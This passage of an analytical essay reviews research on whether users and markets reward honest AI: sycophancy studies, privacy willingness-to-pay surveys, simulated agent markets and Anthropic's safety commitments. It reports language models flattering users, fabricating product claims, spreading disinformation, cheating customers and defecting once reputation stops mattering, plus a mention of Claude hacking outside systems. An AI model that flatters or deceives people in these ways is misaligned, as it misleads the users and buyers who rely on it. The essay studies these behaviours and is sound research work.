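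After each chat, participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing their choice might take effect. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

| Experiment | Versions compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
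| Cheng and colleagues, live study | Approving, disapproving | Ratings of one version | Approving version rated higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Choice after trying all three | 54.6% chose the sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default, two sycophantic | Ratings of one version | Objective version rated lowest, no clear difference among the rest |
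| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic | Choice to keep or change chatbot | More sycophantic version slightly less popular |

These results fit together if demand for flattery levels off at about the amount commercial models already supply. Competition would then discourage developers from making their models much more candid, but would give them little reason to make them more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

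Whether the usual amount of flattery is harmful depends on the subject. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. It also made people's choices less extreme on average, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot agreed with people but also mentioned points they might have overlooked. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, the approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, which was enough to make people less willing to apologise.

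### Users who notice

Some people recognise flattery and work around it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user building a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and the system endorsed them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or asked a rival model the same question.

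Such checks take effort and work best when the user already knows the answer, which people seeking advice usually don't. Many users who noticed flattery told ChatGPT to be more critical. This may get them more candid answers, but it also lets OpenAI keep them as customers and lose little by leaving the default as it is.

Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. An agreeable system may give them comfort they lack elsewhere. The researchers found posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their sample cannot show how common either group is among ChatGPT's users.

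### What people would pay for trustworthy AI

The evidence on what users would pay for privacy is better than the evidence on what they would pay for candour. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in price and data handling. Zou used these choices to estimate how much people would pay per month for three protections.

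| Protection | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

The value of keeping human reviewers out rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Sponsored content is the item most closely related to candour, because a sponsor may influence the advice. Its value hardly changed with the sensitivity of the task.

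Although more than 80 percent of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The willingness-to-pay estimates leave out choices in which people rejected both plans, so they may overstate what the average user would pay.

Zou attributes much of the gap to ignorance, since about 60 percent of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing predicted use of these tools better than a one-point difference in concern on a five-point scale. It is unclear whether knowing the policy leads people to protect themselves, because people who already intend to do so have more reason to learn it.

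Claude was the most trusted assistant in the survey but far from the most used. Among people who ranked both, 59 percent placed Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness, but 58 percent of users relied mainly on ChatGPT and only 7 percent on Claude. Of Claude's users, 76 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Either using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If use builds trust, a careful developer may struggle to profit from its care until people try its product. Publicity can prompt them to try it, as when some consumers switched apps over a dispute with the Pentagon.

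Trustworthiness may increase revenue more by attracting paying customers than by letting companies charge more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing tasks to AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear effect on the amount.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested demand for certification with real money. Its 610 participants could earn 20 coins from a standard shopping basket or 35 from one personalised by AI, with 50 coins worth a dollar. Using the AI risked leaking their data to a seller, who would then charge them 30 coins more. They could bid for a label guaranteeing that the AI system in the next round was safe. The label was worth at most 15 coins in money, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the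 standard basket. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6.

Erlei and colleagues interpret the high bids as strong demand for verified privacy. But people bid about as much when the risk was a random surcharge rather than a data leak, so much of the demand may have been for certainty about money. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so careless bidding would also average 15. The label was also perfectly reliable, unlike any current AI certificate.

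Their results on vague risks are more useful to a developer deciding what to disclose. When participants knew that the risk was 30 percent, about half used the AI, whether the danger was a leak of their data or only a surcharge. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 percent, 34 percent used the AI if it required sensitive personal details, compared with 56 percent if the danger was a surcharge. A developer that can state a risk precisely may therefore keep customers whom a vague warning would scare away.

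### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after a public backlash against the update's sycophancy. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that they called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o continued in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February.

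The first protest shows that flattery can damage a product when it is obvious enough. The second is weaker evidence that users want to be flattered than is often assumed, because the protesters had several complaints. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who cried all morning over the loss of a model that had felt like a friend, and another who thought GPT-5 reasoned badly. Of the 1,482 posts studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 27 percent expressed attachment or companionship. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and objected to losing it without notice.

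*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of about 57,000 posts. Of these, 30 percent were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their views of how OpenAI had treated them. Some users may have wanted agreement, others warmth, and others a supplier that doesn't change a product overnight. A company could provide the last two without flattering anyone.

Both protests came from people who chose to speak up, so we can't tell from them what most ChatGPT users wanted. But they show that customers can punish a developer for too much flattery and for removing a model they found warm. OpenAI's response suggests that paying customers had some influence, though not enough to keep the model permanently.

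### Whether time or regret changes the choice

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people tired of AI flattery over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to no AI. Those assigned a system had up to 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic system felt increasingly understood and continued to find their conversations more helpful than users of the other systems did.

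They also ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user would find it hard to attribute such a small difference in their offline life to a chatbot. Dropout rates were similar for all three systems, but participants earned a bonus for finishing, so these rates are weak evidence of which systems they would have kept using without one.

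Users do seem to rate conversations lower when they regret acting on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted on distorted advice or adopted its values, and those users often expressed regret. However, users rated whole conversations and never saw what a more candid system would have written. Many would also have rated them before they could know how the advice turned out, which is a problem for developers who train models on these ratings.

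A better test would last several months and compare versions of one model, including a neutral one, that differed in how readily they agreed but were equally warm and capable. Participants would spend their own money and could cancel or switch at any time. *PRISM-X* (2026) offers a suitable method, in which people bid for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The researchers pick one model at random, and anyone whose bid covers the cost of providing it pays that cost for access. People therefore save nothing by bidding low and may lose a subscription they wanted.

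The test would need about 1,250 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in renewals from 70 to 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers would also need to find out how the advice turned out, for instance by asking the other person in a quarrel how it ended, and share what they learned with a random half of the users. If candour gained customers only in that half, the main obstacle would be that users normally can't see the harm flattery does. If it gained none in either half, better information would not be enough to make candour profitable.

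## Simulated markets of AI agents: which rules make honesty the winning strategy

In a simulated market, researchers can decide what buyers learn and what penalty sellers face for lying, which they can rarely do with the users of a real chatbot. In the best-known experiment, buyers cannot punish dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, each with a different biography. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements and with social media posts about news stories.

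The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o compared each message with the facts the model had received and flagged misbehaviour. The table shows the results for the simpler of two training methods. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 percent, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Model | Gain | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
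| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| | Llama | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| | Llama | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 2.41 | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12% |
| | Llama | 4.16 | 23.02% | 24.45% | +6% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
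| | Llama | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 5.44 | 1.60% | 1.69% | +6% |
| | Llama | 2.82 | 0.98% | 1.24% | +27% |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though its posts became more popular. Some of the relative increases are large because the starting rates were so low. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, or about five more misleading pitches among 1,024 test products, and its sales hardly changed. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point gain increased its misrepresentation by 6 percent.

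The lies also explain little of Llama's success. After training, 2.41 percent of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches had won, instead of the usual half, they would have added only about 1.2 points to its win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed many lies, most of the gain came from something else. A seller could then have removed the lies and kept most of the gain, but the training did not reward models for doing so.

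El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This is close to the simulated result, so the simulated customers seem to predict first impressions fairly well. The findings on misbehaviour are less stable. When the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

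Neither the simulated customers nor the real people learned whether a pitch was true, and none bought from the same seller again. The detection rate was therefore zero, so no honesty premium, however large, could make honesty the more profitable strategy. The experiment shows what happens when sellers compete only on first impressions. Other simulations let buyers discover the truth and act on it.

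### Staking money on a claim

A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if the claim turns out to be false. An honest seller gets the stake back, so a warrant can act as a separating signal, one that only trustworthy sellers can afford to give. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds.

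Sellers choose the true quality of each item, the quality they advertise and whether to attach a warrant. Buyers see the seller's ratings and discover the true quality only after paying. The seller's profit on an item is

$$\Pi = P(q_{\text{adv}}) - C(q_{\text{true}}) - \delta\,E(q_{\text{adv}})$$

where *P* is the price of the advertised quality, *C* is the cost of the true quality and *E* is the stake. The last term applies only if a buyer successfully challenges a warranted claim, in which case *δ* is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

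A high-quality item costs 4 dollars to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs 2 and is worth 4. The stake on a claim of high quality is 8 dollars, which goes to the buyer if a challenge succeeds. A challenge costs 1 dollar.

| Item advertised as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 4 |
| Deceptive, no successful challenge | 6 | −4 |
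| Deceptive, with a warrant and a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

If buyers challenge a share *p* of false warranted claims, a lying seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Once *p* exceeds a quarter, this is less than the 4 dollars an honest seller earns. A cheated buyer has good reason to make a challenge, because it gains them 7 dollars after the fee.

Unlike the incentive to inspect products in the checking game, this incentive doesn't fade as honest sellers become more common, because the buyer already knows about the lie. The advantage disappears for credence traits, because buyers would have to challenge claims without knowing whether they were false, which is worthwhile only when more than one in eight claims is false.

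Lei and colleagues compared ratings alone with ratings plus optional warrants, running each market five times.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception fell from about 13 to 3 percent of sales, and buyers and sellers both earned more because sellers made many more high-quality items. But forfeited stakes do not seem to explain the drop in deception. Judging by the totals, sellers made the full 6 dollars on each remaining deceptive sale and buyers lost 4. Unless the totals leave out forfeited stakes, the false claims in those sales either carried no warrant or went unchallenged.

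Buyers also had enough money to buy every item on offer, and did, so a seller could get bad ratings or lie without a warrant and still make the sale. A seller interested only in profit would have lied every time in both markets. GPT-4o's sellers lied far less often than that with ratings alone, and even less when warrants were available. They may have expected buyers to avoid unwarranted claims, or the rules about warrants may have drawn their attention to honesty.

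A message could change their behaviour at least as much. In further runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and opened the conversation with news of higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. The news did not change actual costs or prices. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, well below the 46 in the original market. Warrants cut them to zero after the news about fees and to 1 after the news about debt, but made little difference after news of a price war (8.0 compared with 9.8). A separate batch of runs with ratings alone and no such news averaged 132 deceptive listings. Because results varied this much, the finding that warrants reduce deception is more credible than the estimates of how much they reduce it.

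Lei and colleagues also asked sellers to imagine a final round after which their reputation would be deleted. Every seller chose to switch to low quality for profit in every round. Warrants suit this situation better than ratings because the penalty comes out of the current sale, so it works even when the seller has no future business to lose.

### When people buy from AI sellers

TruthMarketTwin builds on an earlier experiment with real buyers. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), 250 people shopped in an online market. AI sellers deceived them, but did so less when the sellers could stake money on their claims. Lei and colleagues report that these warrants also raised honest sellers' profits in that study.

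A working paper by the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Its sellers are seven bots with fixed strategies, such as always cheating or selling honestly for two rounds and then cheating. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what buyers reward than of whether AI sellers choose honesty.

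Warranted products cost 12 dollars and unwarranted ones cost 10. The paper's estimates imply that when only ratings were available, a product from a seller with a neutral rating sold 0.37 units per round. In the market with warrants, a product sold 0.49 units with a warrant and 0.19 without one. Buyers favoured warranted products and avoided the others, which makes sense if a missing warrant suggests a lie.

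This was enough to make honesty more profitable than lying. An honest seller made 4 dollars per sale without a warrant and 6 with one, while a liar without a warrant made 8. Multiplying these margins by the sales rates gives a rough estimate of earnings per round, ignoring the cost of unsold stock. With ratings alone, a liar earned about 3.0 dollars and an honest seller about 1.5. With warrants available, an honest seller who used one earned about 3.0 dollars and a liar who didn't earned about 1.5.

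Buyers paid for part of that reversal. Their budgets stayed the same while warranted products cost 20 percent more, so total sales fell by 11.4 percent and buyers gained less than in the market with ratings alone. Some also lost money by challenging true claims. The paper reports that false claims became less common, but that result had not yet been tested statistically. In TruthMarketTwin, where warrants did not raise the price, buyers were better off.

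Warrants also need a way to settle disputes. Both simulations settled them automatically because the software had access to each product's true quality. A real marketplace would need a judge, who would find it as hard as an auditor would to rule on an AI system's hidden aims.

### Penalties based on complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on complaint counts, for marketplaces that cannot verify claims. They had four language models write product listings based on real brand catalogues. Under competitive pressure, the models' fabrication rates were 63 to 80 percent, even though they were instructed to list only genuine attributes. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals' but became common when many merchants sold nearly the same thing.

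The competitive pressure was also an instruction, so the models were choosing between conflicting orders, which weakens this result somewhat. One version told the merchant that beating competitors was its only objective, and another ended with an order to ignore generic disclaimers. Rewording the request for honesty as a strict rule or an ethical appeal helped little. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their fabrication rates fell to 48 and 43 percent when they were told to win at all costs.

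Complaints are imperfect evidence because some cheated buyers stay silent and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If a seller misleads a share *H* of its buyers, the expected complaint rate is

$$D = p_{\text{det}}(r)\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H)$$

where *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, *p*<sub>det</sub> is the chance that a misled buyer complains and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the chance that a satisfied one does. Yang and colleagues assume that *p*<sub>det</sub> falls as reputation rises, because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less. The users in Bashir and colleagues' model similarly checked less often after seeing good conduct. A good reputation therefore gives a seller some cover for lying, as well as more customers to lie to.

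Suppose misled buyers complain 46 percent of the time about an unknown seller but only 10 percent of the time about a top-rated one. For every 100 buyers misled, the unknown seller gets 46 complaints and the top-rated seller 10. With the same penalty for each complaint, the top-rated seller would pay less than a quarter as much for the same dishonesty. Yang and colleagues correct for this by deducting

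$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

from the seller's reputation, where *c* sets the overall severity. The term *λ* makes each complaint count for more against a trusted seller. They set it at about 3.6, so a complaint against a top-rated seller counts 4.6 times as much as one against an unknown seller, and 10 complaints have the weight of 46. The threshold *τ* forgives a complaint rate of up to 7.5 percent, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty with no threshold.

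The threshold lets trusted sellers mislead many buyers without penalty, and the multiplier does not fix this. If 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the unknown seller in the example above crosses the threshold after misleading about 6 percent of buyers. The top-rated seller can mislead half of its buyers before any penalty applies, and multiplying a penalty of zero by 4.6 still gives zero. Yang and colleagues calculate that a liar who stayed just under the threshold would do little harm, but their formula uses one detection rate for all sellers. A marketplace could address the problem by randomly auditing its most trusted sellers. It would also need these audits to measure how much less buyers scrutinise those sellers, since the value of 3.6 is based on an assumption, not data.

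### Does lying fall only when it costs sales?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the penalty gave merchants a selfish reason to be honest. They compared merchants whose lies reduced their reputation, and hence their sales, with merchants who could lie without penalty. They told the merchants that sales depended on reputation, but not that fabrication could lower it.

The penalty alone barely reduced fabrication. Fabrication fell sharply only when the merchant also received a short note after its reputation dropped. The note told the merchant that a change in its last listing was hurting it and instructed it to reverse that change. A neutral note of similar length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect. Compared with merchants that could lie freely, those given the corrective note and a reminder in later rounds had fabrication rates 57 percentage points lower with Gemma 3 27B and 62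 points lower with Llama 3.3 70B, both open models. The reductions were 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty. But it includes an order to undo the latest change, which a merchant could follow without caring about sales. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because no group received the corrective note without the penalty. It does show that the merchants were poor at working out the consequences of their own lies. Reputation theory assumes that sellers notice when cheating stops being profitable, but these merchants mostly didn't until they were told.

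Even when the instructions warned merchants in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent, although they often cited this warning as a reason for dropping a claim. With the corrective note, the rate fell to between 6 and 31 percent. Without the later reminders, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered.

### AI agents as shoppers

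Honest sellers do better if buyers can recognise them, but AI shoppers have so far been bad at this. Yang and colleagues asked the same four models to choose between an honest listing and a listing for the same product with invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false listing at least 95 percent of the time, and Llama almost always did. Gemma chose it 80 percent of the time when it had one invented feature and more often when it had several. The shoppers saw only the listings and prices, with no ratings and no warning that sellers might lie, so choosing the product that looked better was reasonable. They would have needed outside evidence to tell which listing was honest.

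More choice can also make AI shoppers perform worse. Microsoft simulated a restaurant market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell for most models, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 1,800 to 600. A trustworthy seller gains little from a good record if shoppers don't compare it with other sellers' records.

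People may not notice when their own agent does badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings without asking the employees to approve the deals. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. People represented by more advanced models got better results, but those who did worse did not seem to notice. The difference was in bargaining ability and is not evidence of dishonesty, but a buyer who cannot tell that their agent bargained badly may also fail to notice that a seller deceived the agent.

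### Choosing and leaving partners

In an early experiment on cooperation among AI agents, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired agents at random as donor and recipient. The recipient received double what the donor gave up. The best-scoring half survived to the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies.

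Donations double in value, so if two agents take turns giving each other 5 units, each loses 5 and receives 10. An agent that receives 10 and gives nothing does even better, so selection by score favours agents that don't give, unless others withhold donations from them. Donors could do this because they could see information about the recipient's past conduct. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, and only Claude's did better still when agents could spend units to punish others. The same rules therefore selected for different conduct depending on the model, as in the regulation games that GPT-4o and Mistral Large played.

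These agents could refuse to help a partner but could not choose one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, a 2026 simulation, let customers choose their experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides of a market in which four experts competed for four customers. Each customer had a large or a small problem and could not tell which. The repeated version ran for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise experts they had used before and avoid any who had failed them.

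Recognising past partners had only small and inconsistent effects on cheating, because customers mostly followed the price. Suppose a small repair costs the expert 2 and a large one 6, and the customer can verify which repair took place. An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. One who charges 4 and 6 has the same average price but earns 2 on a small repair and nothing on a large one, so that expert will always do the small repair and leave half the customers' problems unsolved. A customer who reasons about motives prefers the first expert, but GPT-5.1's customers considered only how high the prices were and not the incentives they created, so their choice of partner rewarded low prices more than honesty.

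Two changes worked better. Making experts liable for solving the problem brought every customer into the market, although experts could still overcharge. Instructing experts to care about fairness or everyone's total earnings nearly eliminated fraud, but most of the resulting gains went to customers. In single-round markets, experts told to maximise total earnings attracted customers by charging prices too low for a real company to sustain.

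### Honest values or a response to a price

The rules in these markets mostly changed how sellers behaved without changing the sellers themselves. GPT-4o was the same model with and without warrants, and Yang and colleagues' merchants resumed lying once their reputation recovered unless they kept seeing a reminder. A warrant is enough to protect a buyer as long as someone discovers false claims and enforces the penalty. If nobody would discover a breach, the buyer would have to rely on the seller's values.

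GPT-5.1's experts came closer to acting on values when they were told to care about others, since they rarely cheated even though cheating would have been profitable. But those values came from the operator's instructions, and a competitor could leave them out. All the experts in each market had the same objective, so the simulation doesn't show whether caring experts would survive competition from selfish ones.

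Of the market experiments, only *Moloch's Bargain* trained its models, and it used a rule that did not take honesty into account. El and Zou suggest training on feedback from real users, who might penalise fabrications. Researchers could also train sellers in a market with warrants, then remove the warrants and see whether the sellers lie when no one can catch them. If they started lying again at once, the training would have taught them only to respond to the penalty.

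These results may also change with stronger models. El and Zou used very small models as sellers, and developers have since released much stronger models than any used in these markets. Better buyers might notice suspicious claims and prices that reward cheating, while better sellers might more reliably keep their cheating below a complaint threshold. Yang and colleagues told their merchants to do this, but the merchants exceeded the threshold and lost their reputations.

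A marketplace also can't assume that rules which work for people will work for AI agents. In the expert market with GPT-5.1, customers were more willing to buy, prices were lower and a few sellers took a larger share of the trade than in an earlier version with human participants. Reputation and verifiable repairs helped less consistently than they did with people, and sometimes made outcomes worse.

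## What the customers of AI companies have rewarded and punished

Price, model ability, habit and politics all influence real customers' choice of AI company, so it is harder to measure how much they value safety than it is in a simulated market. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which has tied its business unusually closely to a reputation for safety.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has for years called the company's strategy a "race to the top". He explained it again on 21 October 2026, in a post on X replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI (reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei argues that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company doing it has some of the most capable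 models in the world.

On this account, safety alone doesn't win customers. A careful company with a mediocre model would have little influence, so Anthropic must compete on capability as hard as anyone. This makes the theory difficult to test. Amodei would predict strong sales for a careful company with an excellent model, but such a company would also sell well if customers cared only about the model.

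The post lists nine decisions from the previous year that Amodei considers good for safety and commercially costly. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February, but until June it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei believes this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also says Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. The list also includes refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, supporting California's SB 53 safety law and giving 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

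This list answers a charge of hypocrisy better than it supports the idea of a race to the top. Amodei picked these decisions because they were costly, and rivals have little commercial reason to copy a decision that loses money. If the decisions had been profitable, sceptics could have called them marketing. Both problems go away if customers reward the reputation that such decisions build over time, even though each decision loses money by itself. But Amodei would then need evidence that the reputation brings in customers, which the list doesn't provide.

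Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The benefit of a delay can also be brief. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

Calvin had also listed nine items. Some concern growth, such as deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Another is a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' systems. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei replied that the growth was ordinary business, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other matters better.

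Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has a less flattering theory of how safety helps Anthropic. In April 2026, the company announced a version of Mythos that it considered too dangerous for the public. Two months later it released Fable, which is Mythos with guardrails. The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access, apparently because someone had found a way around the guardrails. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor, but to comply it had to switch the models off for everybody.

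Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, asks why a company so worried about a model would release it and then fight a government that restricted it. He argues that Anthropic has strong financial reasons to release its best models. Developers spend billions on models that free alternatives, mostly Chinese, soon imitate, and in the long run the profits may go to whoever deals directly with users. He also argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively. He doesn't think the caution is fake, and finds it plausible that the slow release of Mythos was justified.

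Thompson's theory doesn't require customers to care about safety. It differs most from Amodei's on what Anthropic will do when safety conflicts with business, as it did over the company's main safety policy.

### A pledge that became too expensive

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose central pledge was never to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Frontier Voices, a website, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the change a shift into "triage mode" and warned that danger could now build up gradually, without any single moment that alerted people to it.

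Calvin also criticised a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, saying it is a weaker alternative to the policy and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defends both changes by saying the company needs flexibility.

Kaplan's explanation is almost exactly the common argument about competition. Customers had little reason to defend the pledge, because it protected the public at large and, if it had ever taken effect, would have delayed the better model they were waiting for. Five months after the change, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models. Some of them may never have heard of the pledge, but Anthropic had not hidden the change, so lack of awareness explains at most part of why they kept paying.

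The pledge also shows why a promise can be a weak signal of a company's caution. A promise to stop under certain conditions requires no sacrifice until those conditions approach, so careless companies can make it as easily as careful ones unless breaking it carries a penalty. Anthropic could rewrite the policy on its own, and it lost no deposit when it did.

Rival developers have published similar safety frameworks. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain the similarity as well as a race to the top could. The timing might help to distinguish the two explanations. If rivals were copying Anthropic to win customers, they should have adopted their frameworks after losing business to it, whereas regulatory pressure would produce a cluster of new frameworks around the time new rules passed. Dubach thinks safety will most likely remain a constraint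 on Anthropic's business, and therefore recommends judging the company's revenue prospects separately from its founding thesis.

Others reject the strategy even if it succeeds commercially. The leaders of AI companies often say that they can't stop the AI race but can develop the technology more safely than their competitors. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, replies that anyone who builds superintelligence for this reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Customers can't change those circumstances by choosing a supplier, because their choice only affects which companies are in the race.

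### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors of whatever might hurt the business, so a prospectus is a useful check on what a company says elsewhere. Anthropic filed its prospectus, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The cover describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

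Anthropic's voting rules protect that purpose from investors who might prefer more profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. New investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to drop a costly constraint, although they can refuse to buy shares or offer less for them. These rules protect the founders' judgement more than any particular value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

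Anthropic lists among its business risks that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also lists its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company can lose a reputation that attracts customers, as the eBay sellers found when they received their first negative rating.

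Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tries to sound like a normal company to investors by playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Only days earlier, Amodei had stressed the costs when addressing Calvin, a critic from the safety movement. Each audience heard the version it was more likely to welcome. The two versions don't directly contradict each other, because a large cost can still be small relative to Anthropic's revenue.

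The prospectus is most informative about the most expensive constraint, slowing down. Anthropic had joined calls for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take the remaining steps only if the whole industry does. It also plans to use AI to build better AI, and tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if that effort fails. Anthropic is thus willing to take on a modest overhead by itself, but does not expect customers to compensate it for falling behind.

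### Why businesses buy

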